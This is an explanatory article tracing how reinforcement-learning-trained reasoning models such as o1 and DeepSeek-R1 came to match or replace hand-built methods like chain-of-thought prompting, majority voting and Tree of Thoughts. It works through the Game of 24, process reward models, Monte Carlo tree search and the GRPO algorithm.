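# How reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning displaced hand-designed prompting and search

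## Hand-built reasoning methods and models trained to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out a long stretch of working before it answers a question. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reasoning models became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of its model o1. For roughly two years before that, engineers had improved language models' reasoning with methods built outside the model. They wrote prompts that demonstrated step-by-step working, programs that sampled many answers and took a vote, and search procedures that tried several approaches and dropped the weak ones.

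Both approaches use extra computation on hard problems. In the older methods an engineer designs the procedure in advance, while whatever procedure a reasoning model follows comes from training. People have tried both on the same mathematics problems, programming contests and puzzles, so the results can help show which works better and whether the two are really rivals.

### Why written steps help

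A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each possible next token is. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the text is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same kind, since its training text contained both. Further training makes it answer reliably.

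A model's chain of thought is the text it writes between the question and the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its value with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only the final answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and 3 plus 6 is 9, which is correct. Eight such handwritten examples more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rise from 16% to 47%. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them.

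Wei and colleagues also tested whether the words themselves mattered. In one test the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, and in another it gave its reasoning after the answer. Neither did better than asking for the answer outright. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which the GSM8K score of a model with 6 billion parameters fell from 20.6% with intermediate steps to 5.2% when it was trained to answer directly.

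The reason is the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so the number of sequential steps per token is the same however hard the question is. A longer input adds operations that run in parallel, but no more sequential steps. To get more of those, the model has to write a token and read it back in.

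Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) state this as a theorem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that can be solved in a constant number of parallel steps. With T intermediate tokens, a suitable transformer can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as composing a long list of permutations, where each step depends on the result of the previous one. A shallow network was enough with a chain of thought, but without one the networks needed many layers or failed.

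That theorem shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will find it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested existing models in *Ceiling of a Task*. They had open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write their chains on two sets of competition mathematics problems, then erased the chains before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling a chain's sentences didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. A finished chain usually contains the answer somewhere and the model needs only to find it, which helps explain why sentence order didn't matter. The models therefore do the computation in the chain, but the experiment doesn't show that every sentence contributes to it.

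This leaves open whether an engineer or the model should write the reasoning steps. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that simply telling a model to think step by step also helps, and that worked examples help even when they contain mistakes. If so, the engineer's examples probably taught the model little about arithmetic and instead triggered an ability it already had.

### Scaffolds and test-time compute

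A model given a chain-of-thought prompt still writes its solution in one pass. Engineers soon began writing software, called a scaffold, that controls when to call a model, what input and tools to give it, and which of its outputs to keep. A scaffold for a coding agent is usually called a harness.

Majority voting is one of the simplest scaffolds. A program samples many solutions to the same problem and keeps the most common final answer. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, report that voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The gain levelled off before 100 samples, as expected, because once the most common answer is clear, more samples only confirm it, whether it is right or wrong. More elaborate scaffolds such as Tree of Thoughts generate several possible next steps,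 have the model grade them, continue from the best and go back when a branch fails. These require the engineer to make many choices, including what counts as a step and how many branches to keep.

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering a question, as opposed to during training. The idea is older than language models, and the Stanford slides trace it back through poker and Go programs that searched ahead during play. Longer chains of thought, more samples and wider searches all use test-time compute to improve accuracy.

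### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the method used to train most reasoning models. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model samples one or more solutions to a problem, and the program checks each one, typically by comparing the final answer with the known one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices that led to accepted solutions more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of problems. In the basic version, nobody grades individual steps or gives the model example solutions.

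The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, which credits earlier work with much of the idea. Its reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were modest. A model with 8 billion parameters went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, and one with 70 billion did not improve on GSM8K. The recipe capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for the long chains of reasoning that later became typical of reasoning models.

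RLVR requires a starting model that succeeds at least occasionally by itself, because if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this limit for GRPO, the most common algorithm for such training. GRPO scores each attempt against the others on the same question, so when all of them are wrong, none scores better than the rest and the model learns nothing from that problem.

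How often a model succeeds depends on how many tries it gets. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 50 of 200 samples right on a problem, so its pass@1 is 0.25. The chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.75^10, or about 0.06, so its pass@10 is about 0.94.

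In practice, researchers estimate pass@k with a formula from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the proportion of k-sized groups of samples that contain no correct answer. A high pass@k is less useful to a user than it looks, because a person or program still has to pick the correct answer from the k samples. Scaffolds such as voting, running tests and scoring with a second model are ways to do this.

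### The announcement of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) presented o1 with two plots of its pass@1 accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning in one plot and with test-time compute in the other. Both plots put compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples of compute, so each further gain takes more compute than the last. The second plot was more novel to most readers. Voting had already shown that extra samples could raise a model's accuracy, but this plot showed the accuracy of a single answer, and the extra compute went into the model's own thinking.

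The announcement also allows a first comparison between training and a simple scaffold. It gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for both o1 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, with and without a majority vote.

| Test | Model | Single answer | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| AIME 2024 | o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
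| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On AIME, a single answer from o1 beats a vote over 64 answers from GPT-4o by about 60 points. The comparison favors o1, because OpenAI ran it at its maximum setting for test-time compute, and voting is about the weakest scaffold GPT-4o could have been given. Voting also helped o1, adding nine points on AIME but almost nothing on GPQA. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per AIME problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, o1 reached 93%. In a programming olympiad, a hand-designed rule for choosing which programs to submit raised the score of a version of o1 from 156 points to 213.

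OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when one was not working. Outsiders had little way to check this because, apart from some showcase examples, OpenAI showed users only summaries of the model's chains of thought.

Others soon followed, including the Chinese company DeepSeek with DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI released a successor, o3. By March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* described RLVR as the dominant way of training reasoning models after pretraining, and as of December 2026, leading language models are usually reasoning models. There is some dispute over how to interpret the scores. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts that RLVR works where answers can be checked, but treats the gains in reasoning as provisional until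 evaluations control for side effects, such as models becoming less likely to decline to answer when they should.

### The bitter lesson, and how far it applies

Many people read this history as an instance of an argument by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Later, this approach stops helping and even hinders progress, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that use more computation. He attributed this pattern to computation becoming vastly cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

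The reading fits only in part, because the essay names two methods that scale with computation, search and learning. In its opening example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The essay's argument therefore favours the search component of a tree search wrapped around a language model. It would count against the human judgement built into the system, such as an engineer's idea of what a step is or a hand-written prompt for grading one. Some scaffolds that use computation also don't scale in the sense Sutton meant, as the early plateau of majority voting shows.

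*o1 a technical primer*, an outsider's analysis, argues that o1 runs no explicit search algorithm but has learned to search implicitly within its chain of thought. If that is right, training replaced hand-built search with search inside the model. The claim is an inference, however, and a chain of thought that occasionally changes direction is not yet a search of the kind a chess program runs.

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of the lesson. When Patel asked him about this in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he said that language models exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example, and objected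 that their weights never change once people start using them. Rogers (2026) questions whether the lesson can apply to language at all, because games supply their own information, whereas a language model has to get its facts from people.

RLVR falls between these positions. It uses trial and error, as Sutton recommends, and when Patel raised mathematics, Sutton allowed that a system there can have a real goal, namely finding the proof. But RLVR starts from a base model trained on human writing, people choose the problems and write the checkers, and the model stops learning when training ends.

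### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that trained models have replaced scaffolds may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

People who say that trained reasoning models displaced hand-built methods may mean that a trained model scores higher than a scaffolded one. Test results can establish that, but they show that training was responsible only if the two systems had comparable underlying models and used comparable amounts of computation. Nobody outside OpenAI could verify either condition for o1 and GPT-4o.

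They may mean that a scaffold adds nothing to a trained model. Testing this requires measuring the trained model with and without the scaffold. In the o1 announcement, voting and ranking improved scores on AIME, which is evidence against the claim in general, but the near-zero gain on GPQA suggests that it may hold for some tasks.

Or they may mean that the model has learned to carry out the scaffold's procedure itself. High scores cannot establish this, because a model could outperform a tree search either by exploring alternatives in its chain of thought or by making fewer mistakes on its first approach and never needing an alternative. To distinguish the two, researchers have to examine what the model writes and test whether its answers depend on the parts that look like search.

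## Prompting recipes and Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers, using each exactly once, into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Researchers have tested simple prompts, the search scaffold Tree of Thoughts and reasoning models on the puzzle, so it allows a fairly direct comparison of hand-built methods with training.

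An ordinary program can search the whole puzzle almost instantly. A player first picks one of six pairs of numbers and one of four operations. That leaves three numbers and three possible pairs, then two numbers and one pair. This gives (6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 paths, the figure that *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports for Countdown, a version of the game with other targets. The puzzle became a test for language models because they were bad at it and because a poor first choice can make 24 impossible to reach.

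### Prompts and votes

In chain-of-thought prompting, the engineer writes worked examples that show what a solution should look like, and the model fills in the steps for the new problem. Kojima and colleagues showed in 2022 that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples, leaving the model to choose the steps itself.

*Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, an online history of these methods, notes that with either prompt the engineer must decide in advance whether to ask for a plan and how many stages to use. A fixed prompt therefore cannot add a branch for a hard puzzle or stop early on an easy one.

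Wang and colleagues (2022) called majority voting over chains of thought "self-consistency". The engineer decides how many chains to sample and how to pick the final answer, and the model writes each chain without seeing the others. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out that self-consistency explores no alternatives within a chain, and that voting works only when the number of possible answers is limited. In the Game of 24, correct solutions to the same puzzle can look different and split the vote.

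### Searching for 24 with a tree

Yao and colleagues applied Tree of Thoughts to the Game of 24 by defining each step as one equation, so every solution has three steps.

The program begins by giving GPT-4 the four numbers and asking for possible next steps. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the proposals might include these:

- 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13
- 13 − 10 = 3, leaving 3, 4 and 9
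- 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13

The program then prompts GPT-4 to rate whether each set of remaining numbers can still reach 24, using "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and collects three ratings per set. The prompt encourages a few quick trials and some common sense. For example, 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small. Of the four sets above, the first three can reach 24 and the last cannot, so accurate ratings would eliminate 4 + 9.

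The program keeps the five best-rated sets and repeats the procedure. From 4, 4 and 10, GPT-4 might propose 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10. No operation turns 8 and 10 into 24, so GPT-4 should rate that set "impossible". The set of 4 and 6 solves the puzzle, because 4 × 6 = 24.

This version of Tree of Thoughts carries up to five partial solutions forward at once, so the search can continue if one fails. It doesn't really backtrack, because a partial solution that drops out of the top five is never reconsidered. Yao and colleagues used actual backtracking for small crosswords. The program filled in the most promising word, and when GPT-4 judged that a remaining clue had become impossible, the program returned to the earlier grid and tried something else. Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%.

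GPT-4 proposes equations and judges which positions look promising. In earlier search programs, people programmed that judgement into the chess computer Deep Blue, while AlphaGo learned it by training only for Go. Tree of Thoughts gets it by prompting a general-purpose model, with no extra training. The engineer decides everything else, including the size of a step, the three ratings and the number of positions to keep.

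### What the tree added

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard puzzles from a public website that ranks its puzzles by how long people take to solve them. "Best of 100" in the table is pass@100.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one answer | 7.3% | not given |
| Chain of thought, one answer | 4.0% | not given |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% | not given |
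| Plain prompt, up to ten revisions | 27% | not given |
| Plain prompt, best of 100 | 33% | $0.13 |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one set | 45% | not given |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five sets | 74% | $0.74 |

On the Game of 24, chain-of-thought prompting did slightly worse than asking for the answer directly. In about 60% of the chains, the first equation already made 24 unreachable. The worked examples in the prompt showed only solutions that reached 24 without backtracking. Voting among chains helped little because correct chains were too rare to win often.

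The 49% is a fairer comparison for the tree than the 9%, because a program can easily pick out a correct sample by checking whether the expression equals 24, without knowing a solution beforehand. The tree still solved 1.5 times as many puzzles, and it generated fewer tokens, about 5,500 per puzzle against 6,700 for the 100 chains. Its advantage over repeated sampling therefore came from how it used those tokens. The tree cost more, probably because the program sends the model a new prompt at every stage.

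Tree of Thoughts also needed a strong model. With GPT-3.5, OpenAI's weaker model, it solved only 19% of the puzzles. It solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed equations and GPT-3.5 rated them, but only 31% when the roles were reversed. Good proposals thus mattered more than good ratings, and search could not make up for a model that rarely suggested the right equation.

The gains were much smaller on other tasks. On 100 GSM8K word problems, GPT-4 went from 86% with a chain of thought to 90% with a simple tree. Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, that a tree reduced the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 79.8% to 60.0%. On the Game of 24, the same model solved 6% of the puzzles with a chain of thought and 1% with a tree, while the number of tokens rose from 8,000 to 36 million. Parashar and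 colleagues attribute such failures to models' poor judgement of their own intermediate steps. The Game of 24 suits tree search because its steps are short and a capable model can often identify positions that cannot reach 24.

### Reasoning models without a tree

Parashar and colleagues also gave the puzzle to o1 and the smaller o1-mini, with a prompt that contained only the problem and the required format. In *ReJump* (2025), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the open models QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For comparison, *MDToC* (2025), which proposes a rival tree method, includes another run of Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4o.

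| Model | Method | Puzzles solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Tree of Thoughts | 74% | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Tree of Thoughts | 62% | Parashar and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Tree of Thoughts | 88% | *MDToC* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Tree of Thoughts | 69% | Parashar and colleagues |
| o1 | Plain prompt | 73% | Parashar and colleagues |
| o1-mini | Plain prompt | 77% | Parashar and colleagues |
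| QwQ-32B | Plain prompt | 73% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Plain prompt | 76% | Zeng and colleagues |

With a plain prompt, these reasoning models solved roughly 75% of the puzzles, about as many as earlier models solved with a tree. GPT-4o without a tree solved only 10% in *MDToC*. Training had removed the need to build a tree for this puzzle, at least for users satisfied with a solve rate of about 75%.

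The table doesn't show that trained models are better than tree search, though. The two results for Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4o are 26 points apart, more than the gap between o1 and any tree search in the table. Implementation details, and perhaps which puzzles were used, therefore matter more than the choice between search and training. If each of Parashar and colleagues' scores is based on 100 puzzles, which would explain the whole-number percentages, its margin of error is about nine points either way, so o1's 73% and Llama's 69% are practically the same.

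None of these tests held the underlying model and the amount of computation equal, and no known published comparison on this puzzle does. Parashar and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-4o with tree search on 100 puzzles at about $60, but give no matching figure for o1. They say reasoning models can cost up to 60 times as much to run as standard ones. The puzzles were on a public website, so the newer models may also have seen them during training, though GPT-4o's low score with a plain prompt suggests that exposure alone doesn't help much.

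Blocksworld, in which a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, separates the two approaches more clearly. Parashar and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 41.5% of these problems with a vote over five chains and only 12.4% with a tree, while o1 solved 99.2%. That gap is larger than any plausible margin of error, although the models and their budgets again differed. Every method, including o1, failed almost completely on a scrambled 2×2 Rubik's Cube.

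Research on tree search has continued. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) uses the same kind of proposals and ratings as Tree of Thoughts but searches more selectively. It solved 81% of the Game of 24 puzzles while reducing token use to 15,300. Better tree search is still useful for anyone committed to a model without reasoning training.

### Search inside the chain of thought

Zeng and colleagues wanted to see whether reasoning models match the performance of tree search by searching themselves or by choosing better first steps. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn each reasoning chain into a map of the partial solutions it visited and label every move as a calculation, a check or a return to an earlier point. From these maps they measured how many solutions a model tried, what share were correct, and how far apart successive attempts were in the tree.

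They then compared two reasoning models with related models that had not had the same reasoning training: QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The older models got a chain-of-thought prompt. On the Game of 24, a single attempt within a chain was about as likely to succeed in either kind of model. The reasoning models solved more puzzles because they made more attempts, and more varied ones, before answering. This is good evidence that training had taught the models to do part of the search that Tree of Thoughts does.

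Not all reasoning models work this way. Given 3, 11, 11 and 12, DeepSeek-R1 tried several routes and backtracked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta went directly to (3 − 11/11) × 12, and only Grok checked the result. Across the whole test, Grok did about as well as R1 while exploring less, because more of its attempts were correct.

All five models also sometimes returned to a solution they had already tried, and continued exploring after finding a correct one. A program that stores its search tree can easily prevent both. But a trained model can adapt how widely it searches, whereas in Tree of Thoughts an engineer has to adjust this by hand. When Zeng and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, the models' successive attempts became more varied on the Game of 24 and more alike on MATH problems, which usually have only one or two sensible routes.

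These findings depend on Gemini's maps being accurate. Zeng and colleagues checked them against 82 chains with known structure and found a similarity of about 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. But Gemini had drafted those chains from prepared maps and people had corrected them, so they may have been tidier than the chains reasoning models usually write.

A further experiment suggests that exploration contributes to the score. Zeng and colleagues wrote four prompts that encouraged models to explore more widely, then selected the one that produced the widest exploration, without looking at which answers were correct. That prompt raised QwQ-32B from 73% to 78% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 76% to 82%. They also sampled three chains per puzzle and kept the one with the widest exploration. With this method the two models scored 82% and 84%, compared with 76% and 77% for a majority vote over three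 chains. An engineer could thus still improve these models' scores without retraining them. For this game, checking the three answers with a calculator would be simpler and at least as accurate.

### What a prompt still has to supply

The exploration prompt succeeded despite the usual advice to let reasoning models choose their own method. DeepSeek followed that advice in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, explains that human-written reasoning patterns might limit what a model discovers. The training prompt for the first version therefore specified only that the reasoning should come before the answer, each in its own tags. DeepSeek also found that worked examples in the prompt lowered the finished R1's performance. OpenAI recommended leaving such examples out for o1, and Parashar and colleagues left them out in their tests.

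The advice does not hold for every trained model. In *RL of Thoughts*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested prompting methods on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The averages below cover seven sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 73.2% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% |
| Worked examples | 76.3% |
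| Majority vote over four chains | 78.4% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 73.9% |

Worked examples helped here, though part of the improvement comes from very small tests. The ten-point gain on AIME, for instance, is three problems out of 30. A small imitation of R1 may still benefit from guidance that the full model doesn't need. Tree search added less than a point to the average, while the much simpler vote added five points.

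Hao and colleagues also built a system that combines hand-designed and learned reasoning. They defined five operations by hand, including splitting a problem into parts, comparing several plans and revising the last step. A network with fewer than 3,000 parameters learned through reinforcement learning which operation to use next. With this system the R1 imitation averaged 82.9%, the best result in their comparison. The system also ran each problem several times and filtered out inconsistent attempts, so some of the gain may come from repetition. Even so, the hand-designed operations helped a model that already had reasoning training when a learned controller decided when to apply them.

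OpenAI's guide to a later model, GPT-5.6, gives advice similar to its advice for o1, telling developers to describe the goal and stop prescribing each step, according to The AI Algorithm's newsletter article *OpenAI Says You're Probably Prompting GPT-5.6 The Wrong Way*. The article supports this with informal reports from developers, not measurements. Wharton's Generative AI Labs did measure the effect of another familiar recipe, telling a model to act as an expert. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, the lab gave six language models graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy, and sometimes reduced it.

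Advice to write simpler prompts applies to instructions about how to think. A prompt also supplies things that reasoning can't recover, such as the facts of a particular case, what the user wants and the form the answer should take. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score only from 82% to 83%, which Yao and colleagues attribute to a lack of knowledge, not reasoning. In Parashar and colleagues' tests, o1, which was trained to reason, scored 81%, only slightly more than the 79.2% for GPT-4o with a chain of thought. If a model lacks a fact, a user can help more by putting it in the prompt than by asking for longer thought.

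Stating the goal and the format matters for a similar reason. A model that doesn't know it must use each number exactly once cannot solve the Game of 24 reliably, however well it searches. Parashar and colleagues removed the worked examples for o1 but kept the description of the required format. When Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy during training, they counted a correct answer only if it appeared between the right tags.

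Shunyu Yao, the first author of *Tree of Thoughts*, came to see training as the more general approach. The 2023 paper had already suggested training models to make the kind of choices its scaffold imposed, such as weighing alternatives for the next paragraph. In the essay *The Second Half*, published in April 2025, Yao wrote that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", meaning that one recipe using language and reasoning now worked on tasks as different as software engineering and creative writing. Yao warned researchers that this recipe would outperform their incremental methods unless they found new assumptions under which it no longer worked. The Game of 24 supports a milder version of that claim, since general-purpose reasoning models matched a specialised tree search there without clearly beating it. The essay also argues that deciding which problems to solve and how to measure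 success will matter more than inventing further training methods.

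## DeepSeek-R1: rewarding final answers instead of grading steps or searching trees

On the Game of 24, models trained to reason had learned part of the search that Tree of Thoughts imposes from outside the model. In 2023 and 2024, many researchers expected such training to need more than a check on the final answer. They worked on adding a second model that grades every step of a solution, and a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo. DeepSeek tried both while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. In January 2025 it presented R1, which had learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers.

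### Grading every step

A reward based only on the final answer provides little information for training when solutions are long. If a 20-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the error could be in any step, and most of the steps may have been sound. A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward. Process reward models are meant to fix both problems by scoring each step.

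The best-known test came from OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a process reward model in four stages:

1. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, with one step per line.
2. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. They knew the correct final answer but had no model solution to follow.
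3. A second version of GPT-4 learned to predict the label after each step.
4. To score a whole solution, the researchers multiplied the predicted probabilities that each step was correct.

Suppose the grader gives four steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90. Their product is about 0.25, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Four steps at 0.95 each would score 0.81.

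The training data contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people wrong solutions that the current grader rated highly. In a smaller simulation, this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

Lightman and colleagues then sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and compared three ways of picking one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether whole solutions are right, did so for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. The order was the same on 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the models' training data, with scores of 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

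The main comparison was not entirely fair because the two graders had learned from different sets of solutions. A smaller experiment trained both kinds of grader on identical solutions, with the large process reward model providing the labels instead of humans. The graders that scored individual steps still did better at every dataset size. Uesato and colleagues had found in 2022 that the two kinds of feedback led to similar accuracy on school-level problems, and Lightman and colleagues attributed their different result to having many more step labels.

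In all these tests, the grader chose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them, though they called doing so a natural next step. Their results are therefore good evidence for using a process reward model in a scaffold, but they don't show whether it would work as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Monte Carlo tree search

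Tree of Thoughts asks a model to rate each partial solution. Monte Carlo tree search can instead estimate a partial solution's value by completing it several times and counting how often the result is correct. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, describe four stages, which the program repeats many times:

- **Selection.** Starting from the question, the program follows the most promising steps until it reaches a partial solution that it has not yet extended.
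- **Expansion.** The model proposes several possible next steps.
- **Evaluation.** The program estimates how likely a new partial solution is to end in a correct answer. It can have the model complete the solution several times, or use a value model, a network trained to predict the result.
- **Backpropagation.** The program updates the estimated value and the number of visits for every step along the path.

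When its budget runs out, the program takes the step it has visited most often.

The selection stage has to balance steps that have done well against steps it has hardly tried. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives this score for taking step a from partial solution s:

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the step's average result so far, π is the probability the language model gives the step, N is the number of visits, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose step A has an average result of 0.6 after eight visits and a probability of 0.5, while step B has an average result of 0.4 after one visit and a probability of 0.3. With c at 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/9, or 0.77, and B scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2, or 0.85. The program tries B next, despite its lower average.

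Researchers were drawn to the method because it had worked well in training game-playing programs. In AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, the search found better moves than the network did alone, and the network was then trained to imitate them. The improved network made the next search stronger, and repeating this cycle led to superhuman play. Researchers hoped a language model could improve on its own solutions in the same way.

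### Guesses about o1

OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained o1, so others tried to work it out. Jiang, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (November 2024) that most of these efforts imitated AlphaGo by combining a language model with a reward model and a search algorithm. The results were promising but had not reached o1's level.

Many outsiders guessed that o1 involved explicit search, and more of them placed it in training than in the finished model. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes building trees of graded steps and turning them into long chains of thought for a model to learn from. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues guessed that o1 used tree search during training but answered by revising one attempt after another. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also suggests that o1 learned from examples of search, but doesn't claim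 that it runs a tree search when answering.

### R1-Zero's recipe

DeepSeek trained two models. R1-Zero went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and R1 had several further stages. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. *DeepSeek-R1* sets out the recipe for R1-Zero:

- **Prompt.** A short template fixed only the format of the response.
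- **Accuracy reward.** This came from the usual RLVR checks, known answers for mathematics and test cases for code.
- **Format reward.** The model also earned a reward for using the required tags, with the same weight as the accuracy reward.
- **Samples.** In each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
- **Length.** An answer could run to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 after that. Accuracy and answer length both jumped when the limit rose.
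- **Duration.** Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the questions.

In total the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. It had no worked solutions to imitate, and no other model graded its reasoning.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The training algorithm was GRPO, which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. For each question, the current model samples a group of G answers, and training adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

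J = average of (1/G) Σ [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ]

The average is over questions and groups, and the sum runs over the answers in a group. The most important part is Aᵢ, the advantage of answer i, which measures how its reward rᵢ compares with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, a group might have 16 answers, all in the right format, of which four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the four correct answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. The format reward doesn't affect the advantages here, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the differences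 between them unchanged.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success on a hard question thus gets a much stronger push than one of many successes on an easy question.

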